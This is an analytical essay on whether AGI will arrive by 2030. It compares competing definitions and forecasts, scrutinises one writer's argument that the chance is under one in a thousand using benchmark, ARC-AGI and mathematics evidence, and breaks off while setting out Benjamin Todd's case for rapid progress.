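# Will AGI arrive by 2030? The case that it is very unlikely, and how base rates and slow product rollouts bear on it

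## What "AGI by 2030" means and what forecasters now say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Building it has been a central aim of AI research since the field began at Dartmouth in 1956, and when it might arrive has recently become a practical question for governments, investors and AI laboratories. Forecasts vary widely. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer who thinks near-term AGI is close to impossible, puts the chance of it by late 2032 at well under one in a thousand. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. It was written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*.

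Part of that gap comes from disagreement about the technology, and part comes from people forecasting different events over different periods. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, judged that definitions explain some of the disagreement but leave much of it unexplained, because colleagues with the same training, employer and data still make very different forecasts.

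### Four definitions

Bouchard defines AGI as a machine that, regardless of price, can think, plan, learn and solve problems the way people do, and that matches them in how few examples it needs, how reliably it performs, how well it handles novelty and how original its ideas are. If a person can learn something from one example, the machine must be able to as well, and if people get a task right 99.999% of the time, the machine must be at least that reliable.

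*Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Tom Davidson's 2021 study for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defines AGI as a program, or set of programs, that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. "Any human" presumably includes the best one. The definition doesn't restrict how the program learns, so a system that needed a million examples where a person needs one would still qualify.

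The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel defines AGI as a commercially sold system that beats a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

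LEAP panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, not when it would exist. That agreement could come later than the system, or earlier if the panel were easily impressed. Questions of this kind are easy to mishandle. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its account of the panel's early results, after readers found an error in how the report had treated a forecast of the panel's own later judgement.

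The AI Futures Project uses the term "top-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, for AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. That is a higher standard of performance than LEAP's 90th percentile, but it doesn't require that anyone can buy the system or afford to run it. A reader of the project's blog complained that a forecast of AI matching experts at "virtually" all cognitive tasks is useless until somebody defines "virtually". The reader compared it to predicting when spaceships will go "almost" as fast as light, where 99% is far harder than 98%. "Useless" is too strong, but Davidson's wording has the same problem, and LEAP's 90% is an attempt to be more precise.

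The same system could count as AGI by the end of 2030 under two of the forecasters' definitions but not the other two. Suppose that in December 2027 a laboratory finishes a system that beats top experts at virtually everything but costs ten times as much to run as the people it would replace. The laboratory puts it on sale at once, and running costs halve every year (an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic). The system meets the definition of TED-AI in December 2027 and comes under LEAP's cost limit in December 2028. It reaches parity with human cost, which Davidson's definition requires, only in about April 2031. If it still needs vastly more examples than a person does, it does not meet Bouchard's definition on any of those dates.

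Real survey answers differ by much more than that. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, as Sarma and colleagues report it, produced median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The RAND team takes the labour question to include economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain some of the 69-year gap. Wording probably explains some more of it, since different framings of the same milestone can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years.

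*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a psychological theory of human intelligence to divide that standard into testable parts. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory a particular weakness. A system with poor long-term memory would fall short of this definition but could in principle still do a great deal of paid work.

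The AI Futures Project also forecasts two narrower milestones that news coverage can easily confuse with AGI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an "automated coder" as AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The "superhuman AI researcher" is a bigger step, at which a company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. Forecasters care about this second milestone because such a system could be used to develop its successors, so TED-AI might follow quickly. But the milestone is defined by AI research, and someone can expect it to be reached without expecting the same system to be good at, for example, tax law.

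### What "by 2030" covers

"By 2030" could strictly mean before 1 January 2030 or by 31 December 2030, and people also use it loosely for a window that runs to 2032. Davidson uses "by year X" to mean by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project's "before 2028" means by the end of 2027. Bouchard's claim covers the seven years from October 2025 to October 2032.

The choice of end date changes the forecast substantially. From December 2026, there are about three years until the start of 2030, four until its end and six until the end of 2032. Someone who thought AGI had a steady 10% chance of arriving each year would give it a 27% chance of arriving by the first date, 34% by the second and 47% by the third. The last figure is about three quarters higher than the first, even though the underlying belief is the same.

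A date is also a different thing from a probability. A forecaster's "timeline", properly speaking, is a spread of probability over possible dates, and the median is the date by which the probability reaches 50%. It says little about the years before it. The forecasting site Metaculus is a good example. In February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, its users gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033 and a 25% chance by 2029. Anyone who reported only the median could present Metaculus as expecting AGI after 2030, and would leave out a one-in-four chance that it comes sooner. (Metaculus uses a four-part test for AGI that is easier to meet than many definitions, which probably pulls its dates earlier.)

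In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP results, the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The usual summary, that experts expect AGI by 2050, leaves out this condition. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the condition and gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039, and the overall probability reaches one half only in the late 2050s. The method is rough, because the product of two medians need not be the median of the products, but it is closer to what the experts think than "2050" alone. The experts are not calling early AGI impossible, since a 20% chance by 2039 is compatible with several per cent by the end of 2030, or with much less.

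Short-timeline forecasts also come with conditions. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Sentinel, a group that sifts millions of news items for signs of global catastrophe and discusses them with a team of forecasters, excluded both slowdowns and catastrophes in a forecast from spring 2026. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by a certain date assuming no slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to push AGI past that date, the unconditional chance is 40%.

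### Capability, reliable products and adoption

Even with a fixed definition and date, forecasters still have to choose which stage counts as the arrival of AGI. The first stage is capability, when a model has done a task in a laboratory or a demonstration. The second is a product that does the task reliably for customers at a price they will pay. The third is adoption, when firms and households have bought the product and changed how they work to use it. Sarma and colleagues draw nearly the same distinctions, between the first existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and its measurable effects on society. By their account, an AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

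The lags can range from months to decades. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector trailed the first adopters by two to four decades. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment.

The four definitions sit at different points along this line. TED-AI requires only capability, LEAP requires a product on the market, and Bouchard's definition requires reliability. None of them requires wide adoption, so slow adoption alone cannot show that AGI is far off. It is indirect evidence, and only to the extent that firms hold back because the systems are not good enough rather than because of habit, regulation or cost. A late product is somewhat more direct evidence, and under Bouchard's definition it bears almost directly on how far off AGI is.

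In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, lists six things that people may be timing when they talk about timelines. They include the development of a particular capability, its impact on the physical world, and the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These events could happen years apart or at nearly the same time.

### The forecaster's vocabulary

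A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened, used as a starting probability. It comes from a set of past cases called the reference class, and most of the difficulty is in choosing that class. AGI could belong with ambitious technologies that a serious research field has tried to build, many of which have succeeded within decades, or equally with upheavals on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which are very rare.

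Forecasting from such comparisons is called taking the outside view. An inside-view forecast is based on the details of the case, such as what remains to be solved, how fast systems are improving, and when enough computing power will be affordable. The terms come from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Davidson treats the two views as complementary, with the outside view giving a starting estimate that inside-view evidence then raises or lowers.

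How far evidence should move a probability depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose a product delay is half as probable if AGI is coming by 2030 as it is if AGI is not. The ratio is one half, so the odds fall to 1 to 18 and the probability drops to about 5%, which is a real change but still far from zero. Getting from 10% to 0.1% takes a ratio of about 1 to 111. The evidence, whether one piece or several independent pieces combined, would have to be over a hundred times more probable if AGI were not coming by 2030 than if it were. Someone who starts well below 10% needs weaker evidence to reach 0.1%.

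### Where forecasts stand

Bouchard's figure rests mainly on the view that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, cannot generalise well enough and that no successor could mature in time. The AI Futures Project relies most on an estimate by the evaluator METR of how much AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic.

That estimate came out in autumn 2026, so the dates in the table matter. The LEAP survey closed in May. As late as August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their timelines had barely changed, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November, everyone who wrote the new update thought one was likely in 2027. A change that large in three months suggests that either the August forecast was too slow or the November one is an overreaction. Mowshowitz suspects some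 of both. He thinks people should have shortened their timelines months earlier, and that some have now shortened them too much.

Sentinel has changed its forecast too. In spring, it gave a median estimate of 2039 for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, with a range from 2028 to 2050. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the group had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

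| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarrow Bouchard | October 2025 | AI with human-level data efficiency, reliability, adaptability and originality | Under 0.1% by late 2032 |
| Metaculus users, via 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | AI that passes a four-part test | 25% by 2029; 50% by 2033 |
| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026, published June | Most panelists agree that AGI is on sale, at up to five times human cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
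| LEAP superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026, published June | As for LEAP experts | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, if nobody deliberately slows development by much | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% by the end of 2027 |
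| Sentinel, via Croxton | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |

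## The case that AGI by 2030 is very unlikely

Bouchard argued this case in a series of 2025 posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people expect AGI soon. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), Bouchard went beyond the forecast of under 0.1% by late 2032 and gave AGI less than a 0.02% chance of arriving by the end of 2034. James Fodor, a cognitive science researcher, had argued more modestly on the same site in May 2025 that the case for AGI within three to five years was unconvincing, but gave no probability.

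At its strongest, the combined argument runs as follows.

1. Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI models, cover what software can easily grade. High scores on them are weak evidence of general intelligence.
2. Scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power, is bringing smaller gains and running into limits of data, electricity and money.
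3. Current systems lack abilities that AGI needs, above all the ability to learn quickly from little data, and scaling does not supply them.
4. AGI therefore needs a new paradigm, a fundamentally different way of building AI. Nobody knows what it is, and even if somebody found it soon, it could not go from first idea to working AGI in seven years.

So AGI will almost certainly not arrive by the end of 2032, let alone by 2030.

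The claim about benchmarks weakens one kind of evidence that AGI is near, but it doesn't show that AGI is far off. The limits of scaling matter only to the extent that more scaling would have helped. The case therefore depends mostly on the missing abilities and the seven-year claim. Both would have to be almost certain to justify a figure as low as 0.1%, and Fodor gives no argument for the seven-year claim.

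### What benchmarks leave out

Bouchard points out that developers build benchmarks mainly to compare models, so they have little reason to build one on which every model scores zero. Software also has to mark the answers, which excludes most of the thinking that people do at work. Bouchard would rather judge AI by whether it does paid work or makes workers more productive, and thought in 2025 that it did very little of either.

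Fodor compares AI benchmarks with psychological tests. Psychologists do extensive research to check that a score on an intelligence test predicts performance on other tasks. Far fewer people have done this for AI benchmarks, and their studies often find that high scores don't carry over to other tasks. The questions may have been in the models' training data, or the models may rely on surface patterns that fail on harder versions of a problem. On a set of mathematics problems new in 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25% and every other model scored under 5%.

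Fodor was answering an essay by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, and one of the two replied. He accepted that benchmark results don't necessarily carry over to real tasks. But he argued that if someone had written a long and varied list of cognitive tasks before knowing what language models were good at, the best models would do well on a large majority of them. That is a fair point, and it makes "narrow" an odd word for these systems. He also explained how a very capable model could be only modestly useful. If AI makes a fifth of a researcher's work a thousand times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the researcher gets only about 25% more done.

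The premise has held up well since. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Two of the six, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, so even top benchmark scores still don't guarantee competence at an ordinary research job.

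### The limits of scaling

Bouchard cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Ord estimated that for this method alone to produce a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next, it would need a million times the total computing power used to train Grok 4. Elon Musk's company xAI trained that model, released in 2025, in a data centre with 200,000 chips. To supply a million times as much computing power, xAI would need a million data centres of that size and five years' worth of the world's electricity.

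Bouchard calls this physically impossible, which is probably true of that one route. But David Mathers, who works at the Forecasting Research Institute and is himself sceptical of short timelines, replied that nobody has calculated how much computing power AGI needs, and that better algorithms, not only more computing power, have driven much of the recent progress. Events have mostly supported Mathers. Models improved a great deal in 2026 on the tests described below, without any company building a million data centres.

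There was other evidence for this premise. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had said that gains from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, had levelled off. Epoch's median estimate was that language models would run out of text to train on in 2028. Fodor noted that OpenAI was withdrawing its large GPT-4.5 model from developers a few months after release, apparently because it cost too much for a modest improvement. Even MacAskill and Moorhouse's side conceded in reply that short timelines looked less likely in spring 2025 than they had six months earlier. They added that progress often has several overlapping sources, so a new one may take over as an old one fades. The data limit could still slow progress in 2028, but that doesn't come close to justifying a one-in-a-thousand chance of AGI.

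### General intelligence as fast learning

Bouchard's main argument is that general intelligence requires the ability to learn quickly from very little new data. On this view, a system that acquired a thousand skills through enormous amounts of practice would still lack general intelligence, because it could not learn the next skill quickly.

Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind that plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players build bases and armies and fight in real time. AlphaStar could not learn the game from scratch, so DeepMind first trained it to imitate many human games. It then played against versions of itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years and reached Grandmaster, the game's top league.

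Bouchard makes deliberately absurd assumptions in AlphaStar's favour, that a human player turns professional only at 35 and has played 16 hours a day since birth. That amounts to about 23 years of play. Dividing AlphaStar's 60,000 years by 23 gives roughly 2,600, hence Bouchard's figure of "more than 2,500x". The calculation leaves out the human games that AlphaStar imitated. Under the more realistic assumption that a professional has practised ten hours a day for five years, the human total falls to about two years of play and the ratio rises to nearly 29,000.

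Slow learning also matters after training ends. StarCraft players constantly invent new strategies. Some top players guess that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because each region has only about 200 Grandmasters, who played the program repeatedly and learned to beat it. AlphaStar did not learn from those games. Bouchard expects such a program to do well in a best-of-five match but lose a best-of-100 match spread over a month.

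Bouchard gives four reasons, apart from the physical limits, why companies can't simply give AI 2,500 times as much practice. First, models cannot learn from video the way they learn from text, an unsolved research problem that more computing power won't fix. Second, the data for many skills do not exist. There are very few recordings of psychotherapy sessions, for example, and hardly any of private business deals. Third, when a job keeps changing, data go out of date faster than a slow learner can replace them. Fourth, even with plenty of data and a stable task, language models do poorly on cases unlike those in their training.

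Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks for decades, makes this last weakness central to his case. In *Game over. AGI is not imminent* (2025), he calls it distribution shift and says that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, have not solved it. His main evidence was a June 2025 paper from Apple researchers. (Bouchard was struck by the same paper's result on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Giving a model the solution algorithm did not improve its performance.) The rest of Marcus's evidence is mostly disappointment and opinion. GPT-5 came late and fell short, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton agreed with Marcus's criticisms, and Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led Tesla's AI work, said AGI was a decade away. Karpathy's estimate gives little support to the stronger claim, because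 someone who expects AGI in about ten years would normally put the chance of it arriving in the first seven well above 0.1%.

AlphaStar is also a questionable guide to today's models. It was trained on one game and began with almost no other knowledge. A person comes to StarCraft already able to see, read instructions and plan, and has usually played other games. A language model also comes to a new task with broad training. The relevant figure for such a model is how much more training it needs to learn that task, which AlphaStar's 60,000 years don't measure.

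### The AAAI survey

Bouchard also appeals to other researchers' views. AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, included a survey question on whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would succeed in yielding AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that 76% of respondents rated this "unlikely" or "very unlikely". According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, the survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked at companies.

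Bouchard often shortens the finding to a belief that large language models won't scale to AGI, while acknowledging that the question was broader. "Current AI approaches" covers everything in use, so the doubt extends well beyond language models. But the question covers only "scaling up" those approaches, not adding a new kind of memory or a new training method. It also gives no date. A respondent could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected a breakthrough to produce AGI in 2029.

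"Unlikely" also doesn't mean anything close to one in a thousand. If the 76% had a 5% chance in mind on average, and everyone else had 50%, the average across the sample would be about 16%. Those two inputs are invented, but the average can't easily be 0.1% when nearly a quarter of the sample declined to call success unlikely. The survey is decent evidence that most researchers in early 2025 expected AGI to need new ideas, but it provides little evidence about how soon those ideas might come.

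### Substitutes for fast learning

One reply to Bouchard is that models already learn quickly from their context window, the text they can take in at one time. If someone puts the rules of an unfamiliar game there, a model can start applying them immediately, with no change to its weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine how it responds. On this view, slow training is something like evolution and childhood, and using context is like the learning an adult does in an afternoon.

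Another reply is that AI may not need to learn quickly if it has already practised nearly everything. One reader told Bouchard that the bar was too high, and that AI could automate all human labour while being less data-efficient than people. Copying makes this more plausible. If a model needs 2,500 times as much practice as a person, but a company runs a million copies of it, the practice per copy is one four-hundredth of what a person needs.

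Bouchard answered that this hasn't been enough even for self-driving cars, and that it would work even less well for scientists or journalists, who constantly deal with new things. That seems right but incomplete. Copying reduces the practice needed per worker, but it can't create practice data that nobody has recorded, and it doesn't help when the job changes. So much depends on how well models learn from context, which researchers can measure.

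### ARC-AGI scores in 2025 and 2026

The best-known measurements come from ARC-AGI, a series of tests begun by the researcher François Chollet. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule and has to apply that rule to a new grid. People find these puzzles easy. In 2025 Bouchard considered almost all benchmarks worthless as evidence of progress towards AGI, but named ARC-AGI as a possible exception. The scores at the time supported Bouchard, since every model scored below 5% shortly after ARC-AGI-2 came out in spring 2025. Bouchard wrote that several years of low scores would show slow progress and that a high score would show some progress, although even 100% would not prove that a system was AGI.

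The top entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24%, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later the winner scored 91.25%, and four teams passed 85%, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to learning. In October 2025 Bouchard suggested giving a language model a video game it had never seen, and predicted it would fail. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a very similar test. The player gets a small turn-based game with no instructions, and has to experiment to find out how it works, what the goal is and how to reach it. Human testers can solve all of the games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 both scored under 1% in spring 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that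 by September OpenAI's new model had reached 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on another.

| Model, 2026 | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | no comparable score |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. On the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses it when it grows too long. Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with its predecessor's 7.8%, but those scores came from different setups. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still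 a very large rise. OpenAI had found a similar effect with the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained.

This suggests that part of the missing ability was memory, and that fairly simple software could supply it, at least for a task as short as one of these games. Someone on Bouchard's side could instead take it as proof that the models can't retain what they learn without outside help, but that conclusion seems less natural.

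The result most damaging to Bouchard's argument is that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The number of moves a player makes in an unfamiliar game measures how much experience the player needs, so on this kind of game the model learned from less new experience than a typical person did. AlphaStar had needed thousands of times more experience than a person. The move count excludes the model's training, but it also excludes everything the human testers had learned before the test.

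There is also direct evidence that learning from context can do this work. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using an open model on a single graphics card. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games. The system tries short series of moves to test guesses about the rules. It then records which rules it has confirmed, which it has ruled out and which code is worth reusing, in files that remain available when the context window fills up.

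These games are tiny compared with StarCraft II or a job, and they require no language or knowledge of the world. The model has no time limit on each move, and a laboratory could have trained it on many similar games. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and said it was not claiming GPT-6 Astra had reached that. So the 2026 scores disprove the general claim that current systems can't cope with novelty, but they don't show that these systems can cope with every kind of novelty.

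### What remains of the learning argument

Two parts of the premise about missing abilities are in much better shape.

One is data efficiency in training. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, calls it the most important problem in AI, and considers ARC unsolved except by large language models and systems that rely on lots of artificial data. Vakde's small model, trained from scratch on the puzzles alone, solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Another small model, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard in the 2026 competition, so people are making progress here too. But the best systems still start from models trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, and Bouchard is right that people don't learn this way.

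How much this gap matters depends on the definition of AGI. Under Bouchard's definition, it alone would keep AGI from arriving. For the AI Futures Project's top-expert-dominating AI or LEAP's commercial system, the gap matters only if it makes the system worse at some task. Bouchard thinks it certainly would, because no inefficient learner could keep up with a changing world. The ARC-AGI-3 results make his claim less certain than it looked in 2025.

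The other is learning on the job. An employee who has spent six months at a company knows which figures not to trust and which customer needs a phone call, and most of this was never written down. ARC-AGI-3 consists of separate games, so it doesn't test whether a model can build up this kind of knowledge over months. Frieder's files are a simple version of lasting memory, but keeping notes on one puzzle is much easier than developing judgement over months, when some of the notes will be wrong and nobody will say which. Long-term memory was also GPT-5's particular weakness in *A Definition of AGI*. Epoch's finding that no model met its employee standard fits this explanation, but it also fits others, such as unreliability.

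The 2026 scores provide very little evidence about learning from video, so that objection is roughly as strong as when Bouchard made it. It matters less to forecasters whose definition of AGI covers only non-physical work.

### New mathematics

Bouchard's boldest factual claim, made in November 2025, was that the trillions of words language models had produced did not include one correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field. Bouchard thought that even a further millionfold increase in scale might not produce one. Fodor had written in May that he knew of no case in which a language model had significantly sped up any part of scientific research. Mathers offered a small counterexample at the time. He had asked Claude about an idea for a philosophy paper, and it came up with a clever objection that he hadn't thought of and was fairly sure nobody had published.

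Much larger counterexamples followed within months. OpenAI reported that by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks in which no single link holds two parts together. The conjecture is that every such network has a set of loops that together pass along each link exactly twice. Later that year, OpenAI produced a proof about the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it, and Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. Because Alpöge was involved, the Riemann proof is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone. The cycle double cover proof is enough by itself to refute Bouchard's claim, because a correct proof of something that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades must contain a new idea.

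One item on Marcus's list was that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had publicly corrected an OpenAI researcher for exaggerating what OpenAI's models had done in mathematics. Marcus was right about that episode, but it was a poor guide to what models would do in mathematics over the following year.

A sceptic can still reasonably argue that models answer hard questions well but don't come up with important ones, or that their success in mathematics won't extend to fields where nobody can check answers quickly. These claims are much weaker than saying that models cannot think of anything new, and they bring the dispute back to the premise about what is easy to grade. Mathematics is unusual in that people, and often computers, can check whether an answer is right, so developers can train models on it with clear rewards. Faisal reports a related point from the ARC Prize team, which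 thinks, based on its 2026 results, that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally. The team's next test, due in early 2027, will focus on the "invention gap", its term for tasks that require creating new ideas instead of applying known ones.

### Seven years from idea to AGI

Bouchard's final premise assumes that today's approach fails. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was a useful critic of the premise because he shares that assumption. He doesn't think language models will become AGI, and his median date for AGI is somewhat later than 2032. But he thought the seven-year claim was far too confident, and asked Bouchard to imagine hearing a prediction in 2018, when the best AI could not pass a science test for 13-year-olds. The prediction was that within seven years, an AI method that was then little more than a paper or two would attract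 hundreds of billions of dollars and some 40,000 papers, and that systems using it would pass doctoral exams in every subject and solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. All of this happened, though almost anyone in 2018 would have called it extremely unlikely.

Bouchard replied that fast progress may not be enough to reach AGI. Language models had improved greatly in seven years and were still not AGI. Even if people with short timelines were right that AGI was another two to seven years away, it would have taken nine to fourteen years in total. Earlier progress was much slower. By Bouchard's count, 41 years passed between the invention of backpropagation, the basic method for training neural networks, and the breakthrough image-recognition system AlexNet. Yann LeCun, who published a research plan for human-level AI in 2022, said in 2024 that carrying it out would take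 at least another decade and probably much more.

But Byrnes pointed out that the right idea might already have existed for ten years in papers that hardly anyone reads. The relevant period for a forecast runs from the last obscure paper to AGI, and a method can have had decades of slow work before that paper appears. He also mentioned that Wilbur Wright once guessed human flight was 50 years away and flew two years later.

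When pressed for evidence, Bouchard said that the seven-year claim was "just an intuition" from watching progress in AI, and that he had no particular number in mind for it. That is far too little support for a premise on which his argument depends so heavily. Byrnes said he would not have objected to "under 20%". Suppose the chance of getting from idea to AGI in time is 20%, and the chance that somebody already has the right idea, or will have it very soon, is only 10%. Multiplying them gives 2%, which is twenty times Bouchard's limit of 0.1%, even if language models have no chance at all of leading to AGI.

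The nine-to-fourteen-year range also weakens Bouchard's argument. Bouchard offered it only to show that short-timeline forecasts imply a journey longer than seven years, not as a prediction. But language models started their journey in 2018, so the range would have them finish between 2027 and 2032. Even LeCun's minimum of about twelve years from published plan to human-level AI would end in 2030 if it applied to language models. The seven-year premise is therefore an objection only to methods that start now. The case against the method companies already use has to rest on the missing abilities.

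### Getting to one in a thousand

Mathers thought Bouchard should have moved closer to other forecasters' estimates. He cited a LEAP result in which the median participant appeared to give a 23% chance to very rapid progress by the end of 2030, with AI writing prize-winning novels and robots doing plumbing work. Bouchard put the chance at far less than 1 in 10,000, and said it was less likely than learning that John F. Kennedy was still alive. The 23% deserves little weight, because it appears to come from the early LEAP results that the institute later had to correct. Mathers himself thought AGI was probably about 25 years away, but still gave the rapid scenario something like a 2 or 3% chance.

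Very low probabilities are hard to justify because they require near-certainty about the argument behind them. Suppose Bouchard was 99% sure in 2025 that the argument was sound. Suppose also that the chance of AGI by 2032 is practically zero if the argument is sound and 10% if it is unsound. The overall chance is then 1% of 10%, or 0.1%, which is already Bouchard's limit.

Evidence from 2026 counts against the argument, which implied that models would do badly at unfamiliar games and would not produce new ideas. Both predictions failed within a year. If those failures were ten times more probable with an unsound argument than with a sound one, the odds that the argument is sound fall from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1, and the chance of AGI by 2032 rises to about 0.9%. With a likelihood ratio of 50 instead of ten, the chance would be a little over 3%. Someone who thinks that learning on the job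 is a deep problem could defend these low numbers, but they are between nine and thirty-odd times Bouchard's original estimate.

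## The case that AGI may well arrive by 2030

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that four separate sources of AI progress would continue until at least 2028, whereas Bouchard saw scaling running out. But Todd also argued that companies could not keep increasing their investment at the same rate much past 2030. He expected that by then either AI would be good enough to speed up its own development or progress would slow. He thought these outcomes about equally likely, though his estimate for the first moved between 30% and 80% from day to day. He considered it clearly overconfident to put the chance of AGI by 2030 below 10%.

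Todd wrote before there was much direct evidence of AI speeding up AI research. The forecasts with the earliest dates for AGI now rely mainly on that evidence, but they also depend on the trends he described continuing.

### Four drivers of progress

Up to GPT-4, models improved mainly through pre-training. Todd estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew about fourfold each year, and that better algorithms made that computing power about three times as effective each year. Together, these gains multiply "effective" computing power by 12 each year, or by about 250,000 over five years. He expected someone to train a model with 300,000 times GPT-4's effective computing power by around 2028. By his estimate, that would be as big a step as the one from GPT-2, which could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, to GPT-4.

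Pre-training looked like a weak driver of progress in 2025, when GPT-4.5 disappointed, but it looks much stronger now. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published a record of its base models' "loss", a measure of how badly they predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown. The result may not carry over from code to other text, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that pre-training has stopped producing much progress.

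Todd's second driver was reinforcement learning that rewards a model when its written reasoning reaches the right answer to a checkable problem. OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-4o into o1, which scored 70% on a set of doctoral-level science questions, about the same as people with PhDs in the relevant fields. GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing. A model's correct solutions can also help train the next model, which then solves harder problems.

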